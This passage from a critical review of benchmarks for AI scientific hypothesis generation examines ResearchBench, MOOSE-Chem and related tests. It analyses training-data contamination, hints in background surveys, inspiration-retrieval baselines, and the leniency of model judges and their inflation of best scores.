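All 12 models date from 2024, and Liu and colleagues' project page still listed only those 12 in May 2026. *SciEvalKit* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and community contributors, 2025), a collection of scientific tests that covers models as recent as Gemini 3 Pro, uses ResearchBench as its only test of hypothesis generation. But if a model's training data extends into 2025, it may include most of the 2024 papers, so a high score would be hard to interpret.

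Yang and Bing report retrieval results for newer models, such as 51.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 54.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. These can't substitute for ResearchBench results because their models chose one paper from 15, whereas ResearchBench has models choose three from 75.

Liu and colleagues say their framework allows "automatic renewal", because a program can extract cases from newer papers as models' training cutoffs move forward. This is an advantage over a benchmark that chemists have to write by hand, but only the extraction is automatic. Renewing the test properly would take several other steps.

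The evaluators would need enough papers that first became public after the newest model's training data ends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out two months after its training data ends, and GPT-4o seven months after. Two months of leading journals might not yield another 1,386 suitable papers across 12 disciplines, so evaluators might have to wait or accept a smaller test. Each new paper also needs its own set of wrong candidates for the model to reject, and specialists should check a sample of the new cases.

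The evaluators would then have to run the older models again to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier set of papers. The unexplained movement in the ranking figures shows that this is a real concern. Evaluators can rerun the old models only while companies keep them available. Publishing the new cases also shortens their useful life, because later models may train on the questions and answers together.

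### Hints in the background

A model that has never seen a paper can still score well if the background contains part of the answer. In the absorber example, the question asks for the same features the authors report achieving. The survey also describes two ways such films absorb radiation, guided mode resonance and localized surface plasmon resonance, and both are in the published hypothesis. A model could copy them from the survey and get credit for the mechanism.

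Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this in TOMATO-Chem, the set of 51 papers that chemistry doctoral students split by hand to test MOOSE-Chem. Twenty-seven came from *Nature* or *Science*, 20 from other *Nature* journals, and four from other leading journals. Most were in polymer or organic chemistry.

Each question and survey in the set has an ordinary and a "strict" version. Many hypotheses make only a small change to an existing method, so an ordinary survey can reveal most of the answer, and a well-informed question can hint at it. In an example from the checking instructions, the hypothesis is to replace barium chloride (BaCl₂) with barium sulfate (BaSO₄). The survey may include barium chloride, since it is the existing method, but must not mention sulfate, which is the inspiration. Methods that chemists have already used on the same question are an exception. The question must also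 be general enough not to hint at the hypothesis, but specific enough for a reader to identify the research area.

Yang and colleagues accept that a real user might give the system a background full of hints, because a scientist who knows a field well will ask better questions. The strict background represents a user who is new to the topic. A score from an ordinary background might therefore fairly measure how useful a system is to an expert, but it would exaggerate how much of the idea came from the model.

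They also measured how the strict backgrounds affected the search for inspirations. The 4% of papers that GPT-4o selected included 83.7% of the true inspirations with strict backgrounds and 80.1% with ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues had told the model to look for papers that were not too similar to the background, and they think this is why the extra hints in the ordinary backgrounds made the search slightly worse. If a background already contained something like the inspiration, the model may have passed over that paper. The difference is only about four papers out of 120, so it could also be chance. Retrieval scores are a poor way to detect hints in any case, because hints are more likely to raise scores when the model writes the hypothesis and can copy them.

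ResearchBench has no strict backgrounds, and neither of its checkers looks for hints. One could add a third checker that compares the question and survey with the hypothesis and removes anything that reveals it. This would be hard because the program would have to distinguish an existing method that belongs in the survey from one that is new to the problem. A chemist can easily make this distinction in the barium example, but in the absorber example the answer depends on when people first made absorbers from AlCuFe.

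### Revealing the background in steps

Another approach is to give the model information in stages and measure how much each stage helps. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) does this with 45 materials papers published in March 2026. The model first receives a topic and a short research question, then the null hypothesis (that the treatment under study has no effect), and finally the experimental procedure. At each stage it predicts the main result in one sentence.

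GPT-5 prepares the cases and marks the answers. It breaks the prediction and the published result into separate claims about what affects what, and rates each pair of claims as agreeing, unrelated or contradictory. The ratings produce an F1 score out of 1, which combines how accurate the predictions are with how much of the published result they cover. Only contradictions count as errors, so unrelated claims don't lower the score. Lew and colleagues checked the method by giving GPT-5 larger and larger parts of the original papers, and the scores rose as expected. This shows that the score responds to relevant information, but not that a materials scientist would give the same marks.

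GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 with only the topic and question. Across the four models, adding the null hypothesis helped more than adding the procedure afterwards. One likely reason is that the null hypothesis identifies what the researchers changed and what they measured. It may also give away the result. Published papers usually report that a treatment had an effect, so a model could do well by reversing the null hypothesis. A baseline that always reversed it would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

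Even the first step can contain a large hint. One paper compared two chemical treatments for plant fibres in a plastic composite, a new one using potash salt and the usual one using sodium hydroxide. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both mentioned the two treatments after seeing only the topic and question, so the question had almost certainly included them. The models had to predict which treatment worked better, but they didn't have to think of using potash. ProjectionBench therefore tests forecasting more than hypothesis generation, and a good score on it doesn't mean a model would do well on ResearchBench.

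ProjectionBench is easier to keep up to date. Its program collects open-access articles from the previous six months, and the models answer without internet access so they can't look up the results. GPT-5 marks the answers, and Lew and colleagues acknowledge that it might favour models from its own family. They plan to add judges from other companies.

The automatic collection also included some unsuitable papers. A search for "mechanical materials" returned a study of patients on mechanical ventilation. The "bioactive materials" group includes a narrative review of low-protein foods and several other articles that appear from their titles to be reviews. A review summarises earlier work and has no new experimental result to predict. The models scored highest on this group, and Lew and colleagues suggest that the models know more about bioactive materials than about the other two subjects.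 A simpler explanation is that the reviews' conclusions were probably already in the training data.

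## Testing whether a model finds the right inspiration

A hypothesis generator that picks the wrong papers has little chance of forming the right hypothesis. ResearchBench tests this choice separately by mixing the papers that inspired a given paper with others that did not, then asking a model to pick out the ones that did. Most models do far better than chance, but it is less clear whether they are making new connections or mainly recognising papers on the same topic.

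### The ResearchBench test

For each test paper, Liu and colleagues draw 25 distractors (wrong candidates) at random from each of three groups:

- **Near papers:** about 100 papers linked to the test paper by citation and 50 with similar titles
- **Same discipline:** 2,000 papers from the test paper's own discipline
- **Other disciplines:** papers from the remaining disciplines in the benchmark.

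ResearchBench adds the two or three true inspirations to the candidate pool and shows the model every candidate's title and abstract. As in MOOSE-Chem, the model picks three papers from each batch of 15. The first round should leave 15 of 75 papers, or 20%, and the second should leave three, or 4%. The *hit ratio* is the share of true inspirations that survive a round. If a paper has two true inspirations and the model's final three choices include one of them, its hit ratio is 50%.

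In one printed example, the question is how to make a cheap, eco-friendly material that removes the dye methylene blue from water. GPT-4o chose a paper on cleaning water with iron and biochar (a kind of charcoal), a paper on making silver nanowires, and a paper on biochar composites. The first two were the true inspirations. The iron and biochar paper was easy to spot because its topic is nearly the same as the question's. The nanowire paper is a more surprising choice, and GPT-4o's reason for it was vague: control over particle shape "could inform the structural optimization of adsorbents". The composites paper counted as an error, although it also describes a cheap material for cleaning water and a chemist might well have found it useful.

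### Results and baselines

The table shows how often four of the 12 models kept true inspirations and distractors. The number in each Llama model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | True inspirations, round one | True inspirations, round two | Near distractors, round two | Same discipline, round two | Other disciplines, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
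| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.68% | 11.91% | 6.33% | 2.93% | 2.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.92% | 37.87% | 11.17% | 0.77% | 0.14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.18% | 44.87% | 10.04% | 0.55% | 0.09% |
| GPT-4o | 83.43% | 45.65% | 10.02% | 0.47% | 0.09% |

A model that picked three papers at random would find about 4% of the true inspirations. That baseline is easy to beat because most of the distractors are plainly off-topic. A better baseline is a model that can tell which papers are near the question but chooses among them at random. The published percentages imply about 3,200 true inspirations, or 2.3 per test paper. Picking three papers at random from 25 near distractors and 2.3 true inspirations would find 3/27.3, or about 11%, of the true inspirations.

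The published numbers don't quite fit the procedure, however. Three sets of 25 distractors plus two or three true inspirations make 77 or 78 candidates, not 75. GPT-4o's rates also imply that it kept more than 15 papers in the first round:

25 × (0.549 + 0.098 + 0.021) + 2.3 × 0.834 ≈ 18.6

The same sum for the second round gives 3.7 papers instead of three. These totals are recalculated from the tables of Liu and colleagues, who do not report them. Even if each set had contained exactly 75 papers, the first-round total would be about 18. One possible reason for the extra papers is that dividing 77 papers into batches of 15 leaves a sixth batch of two, and the program may have kept both. With 3.7 picks, the chance level rises to about 5% and the near-paper baseline to about 13.5%.

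GPT-4o is far above both. It was also 4.6 times as likely to keep a true inspiration as a near distractor, so it was doing more than picking papers on the right topic. Llama-3.2-1B scored close to the near-paper baseline but, unlike that baseline, picked many papers from other disciplines. A stricter baseline would be an ordinary search engine that ranks the candidates by how similar their text is to the question. Liu and colleagues tested only language models, so their results don't show how much a language model adds to such a search.

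The results also vary by discipline. GPT-4o found 75.3% of the true inspirations in energy science and 65.8% in business, but between 35% and 47% in each of the other ten. Without those two disciplines, its overall figure would fall from 45.7% to 40.7%. Most of the gap appears in the second round. Business and chemistry were nearly equal after the first round, at 87.6% and 87.2%, but chemistry then fell to 46.4%. Liu and colleagues do not explain this. The near distractors in energy science and business may have been easier to reject, or something else about the second round may have favoured those papers.

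### Larger and newer models

Liu and colleagues conclude that models' ability to find inspirations improves quickly with size up to about 8 billion parameters and levels off at around 70 billion. The best models in their test all scored between 43% and 46%, although different companies trained them in different ways. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in chemistry, where Llama-3.1 found 43.5% of the inspirations with 8 billion parameters, 83.0% with 70 billion and 78.7% with 405 billion.

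Newer models have improved only a little on a similar test, Yang and Bing's task of picking one paper from 15. GPT-4o scored 48.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.0%, GPT-5.4 51.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 54.9%. Random choice would give 6.7%.

Model size is probably not the main obstacle, because training on the task can make a small model perform as well as a large one, as it did for Yang and Bing's 7-billion-parameter model. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2026), in *TCA-SIR*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on part of ResearchBench. Their model writes down the principle in a candidate paper that could carry over to the question, then scores how useful that principle would be. They give the example of bone, which is light but strong because a hard shell surrounds a sparse inner lattice. A bridge designer could use that principle and ignore everything else about bone. On 240 test papers held out from training, the method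 beat MOOSE-Chem's selection method by more than ten percentage points at the 4% cutoff. Some of the gain may come from learning what ResearchBench's automatically chosen inspirations tend to look like, rather than what helps scientists.

The scores may also level off because of the answer key. If several candidates would help with a question, a model cannot know which one the authors used. Yang and Bing concede that some of their distractors may be valid alternatives. They defend citations as the most reliable labels available, because authors use them to acknowledge what influenced their work.

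### Do models know about unpublished connections?

Liu and colleagues call the task "out of distribution", meaning that it goes beyond the connections in a model's training data. They reason that an inspiration has to be new to the question, so a model that picks it must have recognised a connection that scientists had missed. Yang and colleagues call this a "bold assumption".

Some evidence supports this view. The models probably weren't remembering the answers, as the repeat test on newer papers showed. Yang and Bing's small model also kept improving on papers from October 2025 as they gave it more training examples from earlier papers. This suggests it learned something general about which papers are useful.

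A hypothesis can be new even if the connection between the question and the inspiration is old. Chemists had already used biochar and iron to clean water before the methylene blue paper, and the new part could have been the exact combination or the way of making it. Every true inspiration in ResearchBench is a paper that the source paper cited, but this doesn't show that the connection was old, because the source paper may have been the first on its question to cite it. Liu and colleagues did not check this. They could apply Swanson and Smalheiser's test for noninteractive literatures, keeping only the inspirations that earlier papers had not cited together with work on the same question.

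The models' choices suggest that similarity of topic matters a lot. GPT-4o kept near distractors about 20 times as often as distractors from the same discipline, and over 100 times as often as ones from other disciplines. Choosing by similarity is sensible if most true inspirations are near the question. Liu and colleagues say that true inspirations can come from any distance, but they report results by distance only for the distractors. The hit ratio for true inspirations from other disciplines would be much better evidence for their claim.

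Liu and colleagues also examined 100 errors. In 56, the model had relied only on overlap with the title or abstract and missed the conceptual link to the question. In 23, it had missed a useful paper from another discipline that used different terms. It had misunderstood the question in four, and the other 17 had various minor causes. Liu and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to training data that contain many connections within fields but few between them. If they are right, the models should have learned fewer unpublished connections between fields than the "out of distribution" claim implies. GPT-4o can clearly find relevant papers for a question whose published answer it has not seen, but the test does not show that the connections were unknown.

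### Why MOOSE-Chem's figures are higher

Yang and colleagues report a hit ratio of 83.7% for GPT-4o at 4%, almost twice the ResearchBench figure. Much of the difference comes from the number of papers the model could keep, since 4% was 12 of the 300 papers in their collection but only three papers in ResearchBench. When GPT-4o narrowed their collection to three papers in a third round, its hit ratio fell to 60.8%.

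The distractors were also easier. They were random chemistry papers and the inspirations for the other 50 test papers, and neither group was chosen for being close to the question. Doubling the collection from 150 to 300 papers barely changed the hit ratio after three rounds (61.4% and 60.8%). With 3,000 papers, the five or six left at the end still included 52.0% of the true inspirations. This is a strong result, but it also suggests that the model could easily reject most of the added papers.

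The chemists' summaries of existing methods helped too. Without them, the hit ratio at 4% fell from 83.7% to 77.8%.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of papers that GPT-4o read at once, always keeping three from each batch, and concluded that smaller batches work better. Batches of 60 left 15 papers after one round, with a hit ratio of 71.6%, while batches of 15 left 12 papers after two rounds but reached 83.7%. The advantage mostly disappears when the model continues until three papers are left. The table shows those results, with the number of calls calculated from the procedure.

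| Papers per batch | Rounds | Calls to the model | Hit ratio for the last three papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 43 | 56.5% |
| 15 | 3 | 25 | 60.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 19 | 58.8% |
| 40 | 2 | 9 | 54.9% |
| 60 | 2 | 6 | 53.9% |

The best and worst results differ by about eight of the roughly 120 true inspirations. Small batches are therefore worth the extra calls if the system will use a dozen papers, as MOOSE-Chem does, but they matter less if it will use only three.

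### Finding inspirations without a shortlist

Scientists don't start with a shortlist of 77 papers, as models do in ResearchBench. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides a literature search into finding useful papers, selecting them and ranking them. By *INSPIRE*'s definitions, ResearchBench tests only selection. Several newer tests cover more of the search.

Methodology Inspiration Retrieval (2025) gives a program a research proposal that describes a problem and a motivation but no method, and the program has to find earlier papers whose methods could help. *HyBIRD* (2026), a later study of the same task, shows why matching words is not enough. A search for ways to compress a language model may return papers on shortening sentences, because both use the word "compression". A more useful paper might describe how to train a small model to imitate a large one. The test has 139 proposals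 and about 4,700 papers, and its answer key lists the papers that the authors cited for their methods.

*RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026) tests whether a model can find single sentences instead of whole papers. It distinguishes three kinds of help: an approach to a problem, a more general version of a statement, and a concrete example of it. To build the test, Sharon and Hope searched computer science papers for consecutive sentences joined by phrases such as "To address this issue". If a paper says that a model is prone to overfitting and then "To address this issue, we apply dropout", the first sentence is the query and "we apply dropout" is the answer. The model has to find the answer among 404,371 sentences from papers published between January and May 2026.

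Sharon and Hope tested retrievers, programs that turn each sentence into a list of numbers and return the sentences whose lists are most similar to the query's. Before special training, their best retriever put the right answer in its top ten for 17.8% of the problems, 26.0% of the statements to generalise and 39.1% of the statements that needed an example. Training raised these figures to 40.0%, 41.4% and 65.5%. Having GPT-5-mini reorder the top 100 results raised the figure for problems to 52.1%, but did not help with generalisations.

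They asked five graduate students to judge results for 125 queries without knowing which version of the retriever had produced them. The top ten results contained something useful for 47.6% of the queries before training and 81.2% after. For 64.8% of the queries, the trained retriever found a useful sentence other than the official answer, and most of these came from other papers. An answer key with a single correct sentence therefore leaves out many useful results. ResearchBench probably has the same problem with distractors such as the biochar composites paper. RATIO is weaker evidence about new connections, though, because each query and its answer are neighbouring sentences by the same authors.

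*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is built from 207 computer science papers whose lead authors marked which earlier papers had helped their project or could have helped it. They also checked 894 descriptions of their research questions as they stood before the main findings. A program then had to find the helpful papers among about 191,000. The best retriever put 48% of them in its top 20, and an agent that could run several searches with a retriever found 42%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached only 51%, even though it may have seen the finished papers in training.

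The papers that the authors rejected were at least as similar to the questions as the ones they marked helpful, so similarity could not separate the two groups. This is partly because Kim and colleagues included many candidates that a search had ranked highly. Among the helpful papers for questions about a particular subfield, 43.6% did not appear in the finished paper's reference list, so ResearchBench would never count them as true inspirations.

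Kim and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the finished papers and their reference lists and asked it to name the inspirations. For the projects' central questions, it found only 32.2% of the papers that the authors had marked. This is a concern for ResearchBench, which similarly uses a language model to extract inspirations. The doctoral students' check could easily have missed differences between the model's choices and the authors'. This result may not apply to other sciences, and authors' memories are imperfect. On one project, co-authors marked only 43% to 60% of the papers that the first author had marked, although they marked fewer papers overall. A perfect score may therefore be impossible on any test of this kind.

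In INSPIRE, an agent receives a description of a problem with the solution removed and searches papers that appeared at least three months before the solution. It can submit up to ten papers. Across 476 computer science problems, Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 21.5% of the relevant papers cited in the published solutions. It found at least one relevant paper for 72.3% of the problems, but at least three for only 32.1% of the problems that had three or more, which matters for hypotheses that need several inspirations. The biggest loss came during the search, before the agents chose which papers to submit. Depending on the model, the search results contained no relevant papers for 17% to 56% of the problems.

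The models also differed much more than in ResearchBench. Opus 5 found 21.5% of the relevant papers, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 also searched less than GPT-5.6 Sol, making about 21 calls to the search tools per problem compared with 26. The plateau that Liu and colleagues saw may therefore occur only when someone has already narrowed down the candidates.

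## Scoring a hypothesis against the published one

Finding the right papers helps only if a model can turn them into a good hypothesis. Researchers test this by comparing the model's hypothesis with the published one on a scale that allows partial credit.

### The Matched Score

Yang and colleagues introduced the *Matched Score* with MOOSE-Chem, and Liu and colleagues use a stricter version in ResearchBench. A judge, either a chemist or a language model, compares the generated hypothesis with the published one, using a list of the published hypothesis's key points (usually three at most), and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 5.

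In this invented example, the question is how to remove lead from drinking water cheaply, and the published hypothesis is that a reusable sponge can do it. Its three key points are that iron oxide particles bind the lead, a cellulose sponge holds the particles, and a vinegar rinse removes the lead so people can use the sponge again. The table shows how six proposals would score under the ResearchBench rules.

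| Proposal | Comparison with the published hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Iron oxide in a cellulose sponge, rinsed with vinegar and reused | All three key points, used in nearly the same way | 5 |
| The same sponge, baked at 500 °C before each use | All three key points, plus a harmful step, because the heat would destroy the cellulose | 4 |
| Iron oxide in a cellulose sponge, thrown away when full | Two key points | 3 |
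| Iron oxide powder, stirred into the water and filtered out | One key point | 2 |
| Plastic beads that bind the lead, with iron oxide inside so that a magnet can collect them | Iron oxide appears, but does a different job | 1 |
| Phosphate, which turns the dissolved lead into a solid that a filter can catch | No key points | 0 |

The steps on this scale are uneven, but an average treats them as equal. Moving from 2 to 3 requires another key point, while moving from 4 to 5 only requires leaving out a bad or unnecessary addition. The score also depends on how many key points the published hypothesis has. A proposal that correctly uses one key point gets a 4 or 5 if it is the only one, but a 2 if there are three.

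The two versions of the score also differ. MOOSE-Chem's version counts a key point if the proposal uses it "similarly" or only implies it, and deducts a point for additions with "apparent flaws". ResearchBench's version requires the proposal to use the key point "nearly identically" and deducts a point for any redundant or unhelpful addition. A proposal that scores 4 in one study may therefore score 5 in the other.

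### Composition results in ResearchBench

Liu and colleagues gave ten of their 12 models the research question and the true inspirations, so that a poor choice of papers could not affect the result. Each model worked through the inspirations one at a time, using MOOSE-Chem's loop of mutating, refining and recombining hypotheses. Average Matched Scores, divided by 5 to give percentages, ranged from 42.56% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 57.46% for Qwen Plus, with GPT-4o at 53.37%. On the original scale, the averages ran from 2.1 to 2.9, so a typical hypothesis used one or two of the key points correctly.

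The models rank differently here than they do at retrieving inspirations. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the best at retrieval but came last here, behind the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored between 52.6% and 55.4% in 11 disciplines but only 46.2% in business, where it had been unusually good at finding inspirations.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. The true inspirations often contain the key points, so a program that proposed using all of them together might also score well, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. They also did not name the model that gave the scores, and the choice of model can change a Matched Score by more than a point.

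One printed example concerns dacarbazine, a chemotherapy drug. The published hypothesis is to load the drug onto tiny carbon particles and coat them with exosomes (small sacs released by cells) from breast cancer cells. GPT-4o also proposed carbon particles, but in a gel that would release the drug in the acidic surroundings of a tumour. Its hypothesis scored 2 because it included the particles but not the exosomes. The judge added that the extra components could be helpful, so the low score does not mean the gel was a bad idea.

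Liu and colleagues also examined 100 unsuccessful hypotheses. In 52, the model had left out important information from the background or the inspirations. In 27, it had combined the inspirations superficially, without clearly explaining how one thing would cause another. Another 13 were fluent but did not address the question, and the remaining eight had minor problems. Omissions were bound to be common, since a proposal that covers every key point correctly scores at least 4. The 27 superficial combinations are more informative because they show that a model can have the right inspirations and still not explain how they work together.

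Liu and colleagues blame training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text, while a new combination of ideas is unlikely almost by definition. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

### GPT-4o is more generous than chemists

Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their 51 chemistry papers, giving MOOSE-Chem only the true inspirations to choose from. GPT-4o scored every hypothesis, and two chemistry doctoral students then scored the two it had rated highest for each paper. The table shows how many papers had a best hypothesis with each score, as judged by the chemists and three models.

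| Best score for a paper | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chemists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 33 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average (calculated from the counts) | 4.06 | 4.41 | 3.86 | 3.39 |

GPT-4o gave the top mark to a hypothesis for 28 papers, and the chemists did so for nine. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o usually scored hypotheses one or two points higher than the chemists did, because it could nearly always find some connection between a generated hypothesis and the published innovation. The connection was usually real, but the chemists often found the hypothesis too unclear to convey the idea to a scientist who did not already know it.

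Across 392 comparisons, GPT-4o and the chemists gave the same score 34.5% of the time and came within one point of each other 54.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this "medium to high consistency", which seems generous. Scores drawn at random from the distributions in the table would come within one point of each other about 57% of the time. This comparison is rough because the 392 pairs include hypotheses that are not in the table. The chemists also saw mostly hypotheses that GPT-4o had rated highly, which left less variation to agree about.

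The chemists agreed better with one another. When a third chemist checked 48 of the scores, the third chemist's score matched the original exactly in 43.8% of cases and was within one point of it in 85.4%. The true agreement may be lower if the third chemist could see the original scores.

### Picking the best of many

The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues made the task more realistic. MOOSE-Chem received the strict background, without hints, and had to find the inspirations among 300 papers. The average of the best scores that GPT-4o gave for each paper was 4.02. The chemists scored the four hypotheses per paper that GPT-4o had rated highest. The best of the four got a 4 for two papers, a 3 for 19, a 2 for 16, a 1 for eight and a 0 for six. Their average is therefore

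(2 × 4 + 19 × 3 + 16 × 2 + 8 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 51 = 105 / 51 ≈ 2.06

This is about half of GPT-4o's figure, but it is still respectable. A 3 means the system recovered two main ideas from a paper in a leading journal, and MOOSE-Chem scored at least 3 on 21 of the 51 papers. The chemists might also have found a better match among the hypotheses that GPT-4o left out. But GPT-4o chose the four finalists by comparing them with the published hypothesis, and a chemist working on an open question would have no published hypothesis to compare against.

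Part of the gap comes from GPT-4o's general leniency. Another part probably comes from taking the highest score for each paper. Suppose a system writes 150 hypotheses for a question, about as many as MOOSE-Chem wrote in one experiment, and that every one of them deserves a 3. If the judge mistakenly gives a 5 to one hypothesis in 50, the chance that at least one of the 150 gets a 5 is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

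The system's best score would almost always be 5, although none of its hypotheses deserved more than 3. A judge whose errors were balanced would also inflate the best score, because the highest score is more likely to contain an error that raised it than one that lowered it. Hypotheses from one system resemble one another, so a real judge's errors would be less independent and the inflation smaller. But a system can still improve its best score just by generating more hypotheses. Using one judge to pick the best hypothesis and another to score it would remove much of this effect.

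The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' ablations, in which they removed parts of MOOSE-Chem to see how much each contributed. They compared the results with SciMON and with MOOSE, their earlier system for social science. Each cell below gives the average best score per paper, followed by the average score for all hypotheses.

| System | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
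|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSE-Chem | 4.02 / 2.56 | 4.47 / 3.70 | 3.69 / 2.44 |
| One round instead of several | 3.77 / 2.73 | 4.22 / 3.59 | 3.59 / 2.53 |
| One round, no mutation or recombination | 2.86 / 2.58 | 3.94 / 3.61 | 2.90 / 2.63 |
| MOOSE | 2.88 / 2.46 | 3.90 / 3.56 | 3.04 / 2.69 |
| SciMON | 2.55 / 2.28 | 3.82 / 3.53 | 2.98 / 2.62 |

All three judges gave the complete system the highest best score, and mutation and recombination made the largest difference in GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores. The averages hardly changed, and with Gemini as judge the complete system had the lowest average in the table. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the mutation step forcing each hypothesis to differ from the previous ones, which produces many poor ideas along with a few very good ones.

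That would be a real advantage, because a scientist needs only one good hypothesis. But a larger and more varied set of hypotheses also gives a judge more chances to score one too highly by mistake, and the table can't separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues had chemists score only the complete system's hypotheses in this setting. To separate the effects, chemists would also have to score the best hypotheses from the reduced versions, with each version generating the same number.

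Babaei and colleagues dealt with part of this problem when they tested their system, MAIL, on the same papers. They ran each system ten times per paper, used the average score of the ten final hypotheses as their main result, and reported the best score separately. On a measure of how well a hypothesis matched the published main idea, MAIL averaged 3.69 and MOOSE-Chem 3.15. A chemist who rated 25 hypotheses without knowing which system had written them found a smaller difference, giving MAIL 10.80 points out of 14 and MOOSE-Chem 10.32.

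### Good hypotheses that score zero

The phosphate proposal in the lead example scores 0, although phosphate does turn dissolved lead into a solid. The main objection to the Matched Score is that a valid alternative to the published idea gets the same mark as nonsense. This could affect a large share of what these systems produce. In one MOOSE-Chem experiment, 6,451 of the 7,659 hypotheses (84%) used none of the paper's true inspirations. Yang and colleagues marked them all as −1, though they accepted that some could be good.

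The practical argument for the score is that few chemists can judge a hypothesis outside their own speciality, but comparing two hypotheses is easier than judging one alone. A chemist who can't predict whether a catalyst will work can usually tell whether two paragraphs propose the same catalyst. This is a good reason to use a published answer, but it doesn't make a score of 0 more informative.

The problem would matter less when comparing systems if they all produced valid alternatives at the same rate, since they would all lose the same number of points. One of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests they may not. MOOSE-Chem normally criticises its drafts for lacking significance. When the researchers removed that criticism, the number of papers whose hypotheses Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at an average of 4 or 5 rose from 23 to 36. They think a model asked for more significant ideas moves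 further from existing work, and so from the published hypothesis. A developer who tuned a system to raise its Matched Score would remove the criticism, even if the criticism led to more important ideas.

High scores can mislead as well. In one of Babaei and colleagues' examples, the published hypothesis is that a robot could improve light-driven reactions by combining a continuous-flow reactor, real-time monitoring and Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing the next experiment based on earlier results. MAIL's score for matching the main idea rose from 1.30 to 3.00 when its second draft added Bayesian optimisation, and to 4.40 with the third draft. But the background survey had already described both flow reactors and Bayesian optimisation as promising. MAIL's final hypothesis also included microwaves and a light-absorbing material, which the published one did not.

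If the model could not have read the paper and the background did not give the answer away, a high score is good evidence of rediscovery, meaning that the system used older knowledge to reach an idea that scientists later considered worth testing and publishing. The score can't measure new insight, because a hypothesis earns points only for resembling an idea that somebody has already had. Babaei and colleagues likewise describe their scores as measures of recovery rather than of the originality of every alternative.

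### Rubrics written by experts

Researchers can have specialists write a rubric, a detailed marking scheme, for each problem instead of applying one general scale to every paper. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's benchmark of this kind. Its research section has 60 public problems, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists with or working towards a doctorate wrote the problems, and at least two other specialists reviewed each one. Each problem should take a researcher at least three to five hours.

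Every rubric divides ten points among specific requirements, and an answer passes with seven. In a problem about a family of dyes, for example, an answer earns a full point for describing a certain reaction and explaining how the size of the accompanying metal ions affects its product, but only half a point for mentioning the reaction without that explanation. The rubrics give credit for correct reasoning on the way to an answer, whereas the Matched Score is based only on the key points of the final hypothesis.

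GPT-5 grades the attempts. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in December 2025, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 both passed on 25% of attempts. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on a separate set of olympiad-style problems with short answers. The problem writers had discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's own models found easy, which probably lowered those models' scores relative to their competitors'. Several newer generations of models have since been released, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

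Wang, Lin and colleagues report that the model judge's marks did not differ meaningfully from human marks, but they give no figures. The instructions for problem writers set a target difference of no more than half a point. By comparison, GPT-4o's marks were often one or two points too high on the six-level Matched Score. Specific requirements probably make marking easier, but it is impossible to know by how much without published agreement figures.

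Even a detailed rubric can penalize a valid alternative. One chemistry rubric gives a point for proposing that two particular chemicals first form a complex, and the judge must follow the rubric even when it seems wrong. An answer with a different but correct mechanism would lose the point. The problems are also narrower than the task of generating hypotheses. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), the benchmark does not assess how models generate "genuinely novel hypotheses".

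### How reliable are model judges with a rubric?

Several studies from 2026 measured what a rubric adds. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models mark answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured reliability with a coefficient that equals 1 when the choice of judge makes no difference. On 12 questions, reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had only the official answer. Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and the judges gave higher marks.

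This supports giving a judge the published hypothesis, as the Matched Score does. But exam questions have settled answers, and Lin compared the models only with one another, not with human markers. In chemistry, judges given a reference answer still scored the same MOOSE-Chem hypotheses differently. The average Matched Score was 2.44 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.70 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The age of these models could explain the gap, but a more likely reason is that deciding whether two research ideas are "similar" requires more interpretation than marking an exam.

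Other studies did include human markers. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial modelling, an expert rubric raised the correlation between a model's marks and human marks from 0.204 to 0.627. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model and five experts checked whether proposed laws met specific requirements. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 between the model and the experts, and ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 among the experts.

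Newer models also do fairly well without a reference answer. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts rate 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and soundness. The correlation between GPT-6 Astra's ratings and the experts' was 0.59, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. For a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation was 0.43. GPT-4o's scores for MOOSE-Chem may therefore make current judges look worse than they are. But correlation doesn't detect constant leniency, because a judge that scored every hypothesis one point too high could still correlate perfectly with the experts.

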